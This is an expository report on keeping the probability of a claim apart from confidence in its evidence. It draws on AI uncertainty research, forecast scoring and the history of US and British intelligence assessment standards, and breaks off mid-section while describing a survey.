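# Separating likelihood from confidence in the evidence when AI systems state uncertainty

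## Two different things an uncertain answer can report

An uncertain answer can report both how probable a claim is and how good the grounds are for that probability. Directive ICD 203 requires analysts in United States intelligence agencies to state both. AI systems now answer questions and make forecasts on a very large scale, but they usually state at most the probability.

Suppose two forecasters each give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election. One has run a rigorous series of polls and found that the race is even. The other knows nothing about the race and says 50% because they have no reason to favour either side. Friedman and Zeckhauser use a similar case in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* to separate two ideas that people conflate in ordinary speech. The likelihood is the stated probability that a claim is true or that an event will happen. Statisticians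 use the word differently. Confidence in the evidence, which intelligence analysts call analytic confidence, is how sound someone judges the basis for that likelihood to be. A reader who sees only "50%" can't tell whether it came from the forecaster with polls or the one who knows nothing about the race. The two forecasters should report the same likelihood but very different confidence in the evidence.

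Probabilities can also differ when the grounds for them are equally strong. A card from a well-shuffled deck has a one-in-two chance of being black, a one-in-four chance of being a diamond and a one-in-thirteen chance of being an ace. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the reasoning behind all three figures is equally reliable. So the size of a probability doesn't show how strong the grounds for it are, although in practice the two often rise together.

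A probability alone doesn't show how much new evidence would change it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with a coin of unknown bias. For an observer who starts with no view about the coin and has seen k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen twenty in forty both give 0.5. If the next toss lands heads, the first observer's probability rises to 0.60 and the second's to 0.51. After eight heads in a row, they are 0.83 and 0.58. The forecaster who has done no polling is like the observer with two tosses. One decent poll would change that forecaster's 50% a lot but would hardly change the careful forecaster's.

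### Checking a likelihood against what happens

Likelihoods have an advantage over most expressions of doubt because anyone who keeps a record can check them. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability turn out true. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early table that makes this comparison for 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the stated probability was below 20%, which is good calibration. When the stated probability was 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so those forecasts were overconfident.

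Brier's paper is better known for a score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome across all forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. A perfect record scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Brier added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every figure, but the 0 to 1 version is now more common. The table shows how four possible statements score when a claim's true chance is 70%.

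| Stated probability | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Average score when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

An honest forecast scores best on average, whatever the true chance is. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. A scoring rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to beat the system by writing down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

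Calibration alone is a weak standard. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that a forecaster who always states the overall rate of success is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which claims are more likely to be right. Suppose we pick one candidate by coin toss in each of a hundred two-candidate races. A forecaster who knows nothing about the races can give every pick a 50% chance. About half the picks will win, so this forecaster is well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A better informed forecaster gives fifty of the picks a 90% chance, of whom 45 win, and the other fifty a 10% chance, of whom five win. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09, because the Brier score also rewards the ability to tell likely winners from likely losers.

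None of this distinguishes the two forecasters in the original election, because both forecast 50%, which scores 0.25 whoever wins. Over many races, the careful forecaster would score better, because the polls would often justify a forecast other than 50%.

### Where a language model's figure comes from

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. A selection procedure then picks one, such as the most probable, and adds it to the text. The finished answer need not include a numerical estimate of its reliability. Researchers obtain such estimates in three main ways.

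Researchers can read an answer's probability from the model's token probabilities. If a model facing a multiple-choice question gives the token "B" a probability of 0.8, then 0.8 is the figure for that answer. This works less well with free text, because the probabilities apply to wordings rather than claims. In an example from Lin and colleagues, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability between them, although they are the same answer. Longer answers also get lower probabilities simply because they are longer. And people outside the AI companies increasingly can't see the token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never returned them for its Claude models and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which left OpenAI's GPT family as the only one of the three that still supplied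 them.

Another way is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten samples give the same city, the figure is 0.7. Researchers usually group the samples by meaning before counting, so that different wordings of the same answer count as agreement. This method requires several runs of the model for each figure, and a model that makes the same mistake in every run will appear certain.

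The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. The number or phrase it writes in reply is called verbalised confidence. Getting it takes one run and no access to the model's internals, so it is the measure ordinary users are most likely to see. Its quality varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and scored their stated probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, and the worst scored 0.367. Newer models can still be poorly calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but answered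 about 82% of questions correctly, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the cleaner version of the task.

The results of these methods are not interchangeable. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared verbalised confidence with the probability of the chosen answer in 30 openly available models. Question by question, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. Token probabilities can be badly calibrated too, so neither measure is the true one. A reader who sees "confidence: 90%" should want to know which method produced it.

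### What machine learning means by "confidence"

All three methods aim to measure the probability that an answer is correct. This is what "confidence" nearly always means in machine learning, and what this report calls likelihood. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) define confidence as the model's probability for the most likely outcome. They test it by calibration, meaning that answers given 0.45 should be right 45 times in a hundred. Researchers also use the word this way in their prompts. One prompt reproduced in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asks the model to classify its "confidence" on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and explains that each category "reflects the probability that the answer is correct".

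Other fields also use "confidence" to mean likelihood. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that survey researchers who ask people how "confident" they are in their political knowledge are often just asking for the chance that a statement is true. Elsewhere the word describes a trait of a person, or the width of a statistical interval. Psychologists disagree about whether people's own sense of confidence tracks the probability of being right or the strength of the raw evidence. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) extends that debate to language models but cannot settle it, because the experiments varied the strength and the reliability of the evidence together. Most of the large literature on "confidence" in language models concerns how well models state likelihoods, and it provides little evidence about whether a model can report how good its grounds are.

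### Chance and ignorance

Machine learning has a distinction that resembles the one between likelihood and confidence in the evidence. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with tomorrow's temperature, which no amount of training data would let a model predict exactly. They illustrate epistemic uncertainty with the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. GPT-4o mini answered 6, but the digit is 5, and a model with the right information would have no doubt about it.

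In the election example, the two distinctions largely match. Much of the careful forecaster's doubt is about things polling cannot settle, such as what undecided voters will do on the day, while the other forecaster's doubt is mostly ignorance. Relevant evidence tends to reduce epistemic uncertainty and strengthen the grounds for a probability, so low confidence in the evidence and high epistemic uncertainty often occur together and are easy to mistake for the same thing.

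They are not, because aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are both parts of the doubt that the likelihood already expresses. The standard formula, which Lin and colleagues set out, makes this exact. It measures doubt by entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50% probability and 0 for certainty. Imagine every model of the situation that fits the data, each with its own probability for the event. Then

total entropy = average entropy within the models + disagreement among the models,

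where the first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. Neither part can exceed the total, and for a yes-or-no question the likelihood alone fixes the total. Consider a doctor who tells a patient that the chance of a rare disease is 2%. The total entropy is about 0.14 bits, so the epistemic part is at most 0.14 bits, however little the doctor has looked into the case. Yet Friedman and Zeckhauser contrast two doctors of just this sort: one relies only on how rare the disease is in general, while the other has run a large battery of tests on this patient. Their confidence in the evidence should differ widely, and an epistemic term that is small for both cannot show by how much.

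The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. If a box holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, carefully counted, and you draw one without looking, the chance that it will land heads is 50%. All of this doubt is epistemic, since a glance at the coin would remove it, but the basis for the 50% could hardly be better. Researchers disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty such a case contains. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a learner who has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one that makes the event certain and one that makes it impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of models that remain. On a third view, the answer depends on how close the case is to the training data.

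The border between chance and ignorance can also shift. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until someone measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict the result. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in an ambiguous question seems irreducible when a model must answer at once, but not when it can ask the user what they meant. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of the usual data reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation of a different kind removes it. The formula is also hard to apply in practice, because it needs a range of models to compare and a deployed language model is a single one. Lin and colleagues explain that applying it directly to one model sets the epistemic part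 to zero and counts all the model's ignorance as chance. A report on the quality of a language model's evidence therefore requires another method.

### The question for AI systems

AI systems already give likelihoods good enough to act on. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' forecasts of real events were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Still, someone who asks such a system about an election may well get an estimate as good as an expert's.

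If that figure is 50%, the reader has the same problem as with the two forecasters. Asking "how confident are you?" does not obviously help, because the question usually means "how likely is your answer to be correct?", and one election cannot make an answer of "50%" correct or incorrect. A second statement, about the grounds for the figure, would need its own meaning. Candidates from mathematicians include second-order probability, which spreads belief over several possible values of the probability, and imprecise probability, which replaces the single number with a range. But a language model can write "low confidence" even when the words don't reflect anything about its evidence. Should an AI system's answer include both statements, and what would have to be true of the system for the second one to mean anything?

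## How intelligence agencies came to report the two separately

American intelligence analysts first tried to define their probability words. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment the agencies write for senior officials, called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, all of whom had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

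Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), which includes a table he and a colleague, Max Foster, had drawn up to prevent such misunderstandings.

| Phrase | Chance that it stands for |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
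| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

An earlier version of the table had 11 phrases. Kent and Foster abandoned it partly because intelligence data were too inexact to justify such fine distinctions. So the general quality of the evidence influenced the table, but the "give or take" for each phrase is the same whether a judgment has excellent sources or hardly any.

One of Kent's own examples shows what this leaves out. An officer calls an airfield in aerial photographs "almost certainly" military, because the only aircraft there are military and the support area looks like those at other military airfields. The officer adds that the country will "probably" extend the runways at some point, an estimate that Kent notes is based on the logic of the situation, with almost no evidence. The two judgments differ by about 18 percentage points on his scale, but a reader would not learn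 that the first rests on photographs and the second on reasoning alone.

Kent made one allowance for poor evidence. He wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds they could not estimate. Evidence was therefore either good enough for odds or not. He also noticed that writers disliked a bare "it is likely" because it sounded more confident than the situation justified. They softened it to "we believe it is likely", but almost never meant to change the odds. Since "we believe" was itself an accepted synonym for "probable", a literal reader could multiply 75% by 75% and get 56%. Kent ruled that the extra words had no effect. The writers seem to have wanted a way to qualify the basis of a judgment without lowering its probability, and his table did not give them one.

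Other grading systems of the time mixed the two ideas. Military attachés graded the content of their reports from 1 to 6. A 1 meant corroboration by other independent or reliable sources, grades 2 to 5 gave the likelihood, from "probably true" to "probably false", and a 6 meant there was too little evidence to judge.

Even the scale for likelihood met resistance. Wark surveyed usage in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other expressions. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary and settled for persuading people one at a time.

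### The 1976 trial of percentages and letters

In the 1970s, Defense Department officials began to ask for numbers instead of phrases like "it is believed", and also to ask how good the underlying intelligence was. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) quotes an October 1975 complaint from Anthony Cordesman, who evaluated intelligence reports for the Secretary of Defense's office. He wrote that readers too often had "no way of knowing the reliability of the data they are given".

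The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the military, responded in January 1976 with a trial that reported the two separately. Analysts put a percentage in the text for the probability that a judgment was valid, followed by a letter for their confidence in the source material (A for high, B for medium, C for low). The agency used the system in its short current notices and appraisals and in some of its longer estimates. It then asked 750 readers of the notices for their opinions, and 128 replied.

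Most of those who replied liked the percentages, which they said increased their confidence in the information and made briefings more credible. They showed "little enthusiasm" for the letters. In July 1976 the agency extended percentages to all major judgments in the notices and dropped the letters.

This is weak evidence against reporting confidence separately. Only 17% of the readers answered, and those who felt strongly may have been more likely to do so. The survey measured whether readers found the system useful, not whether they understood it or made better decisions with it. The letters also covered only the sources and left out the analyst's reasoning and assumptions, which can be weak even when every source is good. Readers couldn't tell from a "C" alone what was wrong with the sources.

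The percentages lasted until at least August 1977 and, Marchio thinks, probably about two more years. Their main supporters had left office by then. Some analysts worried that a figure such as 70% made a hunch look more precise than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote notices at the time, told Marchio that the agency had also failed to track consistently whether its judgments came true. Without that record, nobody could check how well calibrated the percentages were.

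For the next twenty-five years "confidence" had no settled meaning in American intelligence. The fullest account of this period is a National Intelligence University paper that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released in 2024. It describes products in which the Defense Intelligence Agency took confidence in the evidence into account when setting the numerical odds, so one figure reflected both likelihood and confidence. In 1984 a committee on weapons and space systems produced a table that, like Kent's, matched expressions of likelihood to ranges of probability, but called it a "Confidence Level Table."

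### "High confidence" in the Iraq estimate

The lack of definitions mattered most in October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq. The US Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) ended its key judgments with a box listing confidence levels. It gave high confidence to four statements, including that Iraq had banned chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its weapons programmes. It gave moderate confidence to the judgment that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was "likely" to have one by 2007 to 2009. It gave low confidence to its assessment of three questions: when Saddam Hussein would use weapons of mass destruction, whether he would attack the United States covertly, and whether in desperation he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda.

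The key judgments did not explain what the confidence levels meant, and the box used them in several ways. The high-confidence statements had no likelihood attached, so a reader could take "high confidence" to mean that Iraq almost certainly had the weapons, that the evidence was excellent, or both. The moderate label covered two judgments, one about the present and one about a date five years away, for which the evidence must have been very different. The low-confidence items were questions, so the label described the agencies' ability to answer them. The likelihood for one of them appeared elsewhere in the text, in a judgment that Iraq "probably would attempt" covert attacks on the United States if the regime feared for its survival. Readers had to combine the two passages themselves to get "probably, with low confidence".

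The agencies also admitted in the text that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, and then estimated that it was probably at least 100 metric tons. They could still have high confidence that a stockpile existed without knowing its size, but the admission made it important to know what that confidence was based on.

The public did not see the labels at first. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the agencies had removed the confidence box from the version they published in October 2002. The White House released excerpts of the classified text the following July, and a copy in the records of the Australian Parliament marks the words the public version left out.

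After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, no stockpiles of biological agents and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, concluded that the main assessments "were all wrong", although the agencies had been right that some Iraqi missiles exceeded the permitted range. The commission made a separate criticism that the agencies had failed to convey how thin the intelligence was. Almost all the information on mobile biological weapons plants, for example, came from one source, known as Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also found that daily briefings could make a claim look well confirmed when every report came from the same source.

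This is a strong case for telling readers about the evidence as well as the odds, but a well-defined confidence scale may not have prevented the error. According to the commission, analysts had started to treat contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. They set aside evidence that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying suited rockets better than nuclear centrifuges. Analysts who reasoned this way would probably have overrated their evidence on any scale. A confidence level gives readers the analyst's view of the evidence, so it can reflect only the weaknesses that the analyst has noticed.

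### New rules between 2004 and 2015

Congress passed a law in 2004 that reorganised the intelligence agencies and made them evaluate their own analysis. One test was whether reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The law did not explain how uncertainty and confidence differed.

The National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, offered an answer in 2005. It began to print a box in each estimate under the title "What We Mean When We Say", which Marchio reproduces. The box treats likelihood and confidence as two different things and defines three confidence levels:

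- High confidence generally means that a judgment rests on high-quality information, or that the nature of the issue makes a solid judgment possible. The judgment may still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence generally means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for the higher level.
- Low confidence generally means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

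These definitions were a clear improvement on 2002, but they still leave room for disagreement because an analyst may claim high confidence based on either the information or the nature of the issue. In the box, the council also kept a term close to Kent's "possible". It used "might" when it could not assess a likelihood, usually because the information was missing or too sketchy.

The definitions did not bind the other agencies. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued the first version of ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards. Analysts had to give their level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but the directive did not define the levels. According to the National Intelligence University paper, most agencies adopted the three labels but applied different criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first. Some also considered the number and nature of the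 assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. Two agencies with the same evidence could therefore choose different labels. ODNI drafted standards for expressing uncertainty in 2007 and 2008 but never approved them.

Analysts argued on internal blogs about the difference between likelihood and confidence. One suggested that the confusion came from using a single scale for "concepts that require at least two scales". Senior readers also complained, particularly about sentences that contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, issued guidance that defined probability as the likelihood that an event would occur and analytic confidence as "the degree of conviction in an analytic judgment", which mainly reflected trust in the sources. He required the President's Daily Brief and the National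 Intelligence Council's reports to put the two in separate statements, but let other offices decide whether to use confidence levels at all.

Cardillo's wording shows how hard it is to separate likelihood from confidence in the evidence. The reference to sources suggests confidence in the evidence, but "conviction" on its own suggests likelihood. In ordinary English, someone with great conviction that an event will happen thinks it very likely.

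### What ICD 203 now requires

The current text of the directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), dates from January 2015. It asks analysts to explain the uncertainty in each major judgment, specifically the likelihood of the event and their "confidence in the basis for this judgment". For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms.

| Probability | Preferred terms, first set | Preferred terms, second set |
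|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The directive discourages analysts from mixing the two sets. Analysts who mix them must add a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing.

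The rules for confidence are much looser. Confidence "may be based on" the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. The directive gives "high confidence" as an example of a confidence level but does not define high, moderate or low, or require analysts to use those labels. Analysts should, however, describe the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and show how far a judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should also name developments that would make the judgment more or less certain.

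Analysts who use a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. In a made-up example from the university's paper, the first sentence says Sylvania "probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", and a new sentence gives moderate confidence and the reasons for it. "We have moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade" would break the rule. The Iraq estimate's nuclear judgment would also break it if an analyst put its confidence label and its "likely" in one sentence.

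But a sentence can obey this ban on combining a confidence level with a likelihood term and still confuse the two ideas. "We have high confidence that Iraq possesses chemical weapons" complies because it contains no likelihood term. The reader has to guess the probability, and the obvious guess is that "high confidence" means "very likely". Only the directive's broader request to state both likelihood and confidence guards against this.

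ODNI has since amended the directive twice. The amendments concern the official who handles complaints about biased or politicised analysis, and annual training for analysts. Neither changes the rules on uncertainty, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists ICD 203.

### The National Intelligence University's critique

The university's paper uses information up to April 2019, four years after the directive took effect, and concludes that the confusion had continued. The National Intelligence Council had hired a contractor to work out what confidence levels represented. A working group from several agencies had looked for better ways to convey uncertainty, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018.

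The paper's most serious objection is that the same factors determine both likelihood and confidence. Poor sources give an analyst reason both to choose a less extreme probability and to lower the confidence level. If so, it is unclear what the confidence level adds. The paper calls the two judgments "separate but not separable" and dismisses pairing "almost certainly" with "low confidence" as nonsensical.

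Likelihood and confidence do share some inputs, but they can still differ. The two observers of the coin both worked from counts of heads and tosses, and they reached the same probability on very different amounts of evidence. The objection is stronger as a point about practice. A reader who sees "probably" with "low confidence" can't tell whether the analyst has already lowered the probability because the sources are weak. If both the analyst and the reader lower it, the weak sources count twice. ICD 203 gives neither of them guidance on whether to make this adjustment.

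The paper also finds that agencies still define and use the levels differently, and that analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default for most products. It gives no count, so we don't know how common this is. If it is common, though, the label is nearly useless, because well-supported and poorly supported judgments would both receive it. Analysts have an obvious reason to prefer the middle level, since they may be blamed if a judgment marked "high" is wrong, and readers may ignore one marked "low". If a forecaster always gave a likelihood of 50%, their record would soon show that the forecasts were uninformative, but the agencies have no comparable score for confidence levels.

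The paper sets out four options and asks its readers to choose between them:

- Reinforce the present system, with common definitions in ICD 203 and a requirement that every agency use them. The authors suggest a trial first, with a real possibility that the agencies will reject the result.
- Refine the idea itself, on the view that better guidance cannot repair a faulty concept. Confidence levels borrow from statistics, where a formula connects the data to the stated confidence, and intelligence analysis has usually had no such formula.
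- Replace confidence levels with another way of conveying uncertainty.
- Do nothing.

Reinforcing the system only makes sense if the concept behind it is sound, and the paper suggests that the concept itself is the problem. An unnamed contributor quoted in the paper proposes the more limited approach of identifying the subjects in which analysts can usefully state degrees of confidence.

### British practice and newer proposals

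Britain has gone further in explaining what its confidence ratings cover. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes two separate frameworks. The Probability Yardstick expresses likelihood in seven terms, from "remote chance" to "almost certain". It grew out of a scale that Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s, according to the government. Analytical Confidence Ratings of high, moderate or low describe "the soundness and stability of the foundations" of that likelihood.

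Analysts choose the rating with a standard tool that covers three categories: the information and its sources, the rigour of their analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what could reduce it. This addresses two of the American complaints, because every analyst uses the same criteria and the reader gets a reason along with the rating. But the published guidance gives no results, so it doesn't show whether different analysts reach the same rating or whether readers benefit.

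Under the guidance, confidence can also indicate how susceptible a judgment is to change. The coin example illustrates this property, which is one of the three dimensions of confidence that Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish. Because of the volatility category, the rating covers more than the quality of the evidence, so excellent information about a fast-moving crisis might earn a lower rating than equally good information about a stable situation.

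ICD 203 has a term for an even chance, but the British scale does not. Its "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%, so an analyst has to lean one way or the other. Even odds do warrant some suspicion. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, examined assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces and found that the "50–50" ones were less rigorous and less useful to readers than the others. The election forecaster with no information may be the more common of the two, but the British scale also leaves no term for the careful forecaster whose polls show an even race.

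Newer proposals disagree about whether to keep separate statements of likelihood and confidence. Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, doubts that a probability is the right starting point when there are few comparable past cases. Levin imagines a man who went to 4 of the last 17 parties he was invited to, which suggests a 24% chance that he will go to the next one. But he went to three of the five that his wife's friends gave and none of the seven that his colleagues gave, so the figure could as easily be 60% or zero. Levin proposes that analysts first work out their "analytic certainty" by mapping the argument for a judgment, and treat the probability they give readers as a separate matter of communication.

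A proposal from Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, instead combines likelihood and confidence in a single probability. In *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, Jackisch (2026) has the analyst start with the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, and then estimate a probability from the details of the case. The more confident the analyst is in the evidence, the further the final figure moves from the base rate towards that estimate. If the base rate is 10% and the analyst's estimate is 60%, the final figure stays close to 10% when confidence is low and approaches 60% when it is high. Jackisch argues that readers of intelligence need a single usable probability. The method also means that the analyst allows for weak evidence before the reader sees the figure. But a reader who receives only the result can't tell whether 30% comes from good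 evidence or is a compromise between a base rate and a weakly supported guess.

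## What a confidence level is supposed to measure

Analysts have to decide what confidence in the evidence measures before they can report it. "Low confidence" may mean that the sources are poor, that colleagues disagree, or that a report due next week could change the answer. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a single label can't show which of these an analyst has in mind. The American guidelines list several criteria but no method for combining them, and some of the criteria are only rough signs of something else. For example, a larger number of sources counts as grounds for more confidence, even though one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction.

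Friedman and Zeckhauser propose three dimensions instead: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. They define all three in terms of second-order uncertainty, an analyst's belief about what the right probability is. An analyst who says 60% may think that 50% and 70% are almost as defensible, or that anything outside 58% to 62% would be a mistake. The dimensions correspond to stages of Bayesian reasoning, in which a person revises a prior belief as evidence comes in. Reliability concerns how much the prior still matters, range concerns what the analyst believes now, and responsiveness concerns how that belief may change.

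### Reliability of the available evidence

A judgment is reliable in this sense if it depends on facts about the case and not on what the analyst assumed beforehand. To quantify this, Friedman and Zeckhauser propose comparing the analyst's second-order uncertainty with what it would have been if the analyst had started by giving every hypothesis equal weight. A small difference means the analyst's prior assumptions have little influence.

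Suppose an analyst has a prior hunch that a coin of unknown bias favours heads, and gives that hunch as much weight as having already seen eight heads in ten tosses. After seeing five heads in ten real tosses, the analyst puts the chance of heads at 64%. Someone with no hunch would say 50%, so the hunch adds 14 points. After 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses, it would add only 0.3 points.

A judgment can have a very high likelihood and still rate low on this dimension. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, briefed President Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme, but he gave the judgment with low confidence because analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts, such as a reprocessing facility. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, which a low-confidence judgment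 could hardly justify, and decided not to strike. He understood Hayden's pairing of high likelihood with low confidence, although the National Intelligence University's paper called a very similar pairing nonsensical.

However, the proposed measure wrongly gives a perfect score to the election forecaster who has seen no polls. A forecaster who starts with no view and learns nothing has exactly the second-order uncertainty of someone with an uninformed prior, so the difference is zero. The measure can detect reliance on prejudice, but the other two dimensions have to detect a simple lack of evidence.

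### Range of reasonable opinion

The second dimension is how widely the plausible answers vary. Friedman and Zeckhauser measure it as the spread of the analyst's uncertainty about the probability itself, much as a statistician reports an interval around an estimate.

More evidence usually narrows the range, but not always. Climate scientists estimate future warming with detailed simulations that leave little room for personal assumptions, yet different models and data sets can give substantially different results, so the range can stay wide even when the evidence is reliable. A strong prior can also make the range narrow without much evidence. For example, a person who accepts a trusted expert's opinion may see no room for disagreement without having examined any evidence about the case.

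President Obama once asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after recent successes. But Morell had worked on the Iraq weapons assessments and had become wary of circumstantial evidence. An average of about 78% would have hidden both the disagreement and the reason for it.

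This example also shows that "range of reasonable opinion" has two meanings. The formula describes the spread of one analyst's beliefs, but the Abbottabad case involves disagreement between people. Members of a group can disagree widely even if each is sure of their own figure, or all agree on 50% while thinking that many other figures are defensible. Anyone reporting this dimension should say which range they mean.

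### Responsiveness to new information

The third dimension is how far an analyst expects a probability to move with further work. In principle, this is the analyst's uncertainty about what the estimate will be at some future date. In the coin example, the observer who has seen two tosses expects the next toss to change the estimate much more than the observer who has seen forty does.

If someone melts the coin down before the next toss, neither observer can learn anything more, so neither probability will change. The first observer still has a much wider range of plausible values for the coin's bias. Responsiveness therefore depends on what analysts can find out later as well as on what they know now. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any estimate of the chance of war is speculative and open to disagreement, so it would rate low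 confidence on the first two dimensions. But more study is unlikely to change the estimate much in the time available, so it could rate high confidence on the third.

The search for bin Laden shows the same separation over time. When officials first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to look for more evidence. By the following spring they had tried every feasible method and still couldn't identify the occupants. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed.

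Responsiveness therefore has no fixed value for a given judgment. It will be higher for a reader who can pay for a year of research than for one who must decide tonight. Anyone who includes responsiveness in a confidence level needs to state a period and an amount of effort, which neither ICD 203 nor the British guidance requires.

### Whether people can tell the dimensions apart

To test whether people other than theorists could apply these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave each person ten forecasting questions from a list of twenty. One was about the chance that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 presidential election. The paper dates the survey to June 2017, but the questions are worded as if the events of 2016 had not yet happened, so the year is probably a mistake.

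For each question, respondents gave a probability and then rated, on five-point scales, how much they agreed that they could defend the estimate with a substantial amount of reliable information, that reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and that their own answer could change substantially if they studied the subject further. The researchers reversed the last two scales so that a higher number always meant more confidence.

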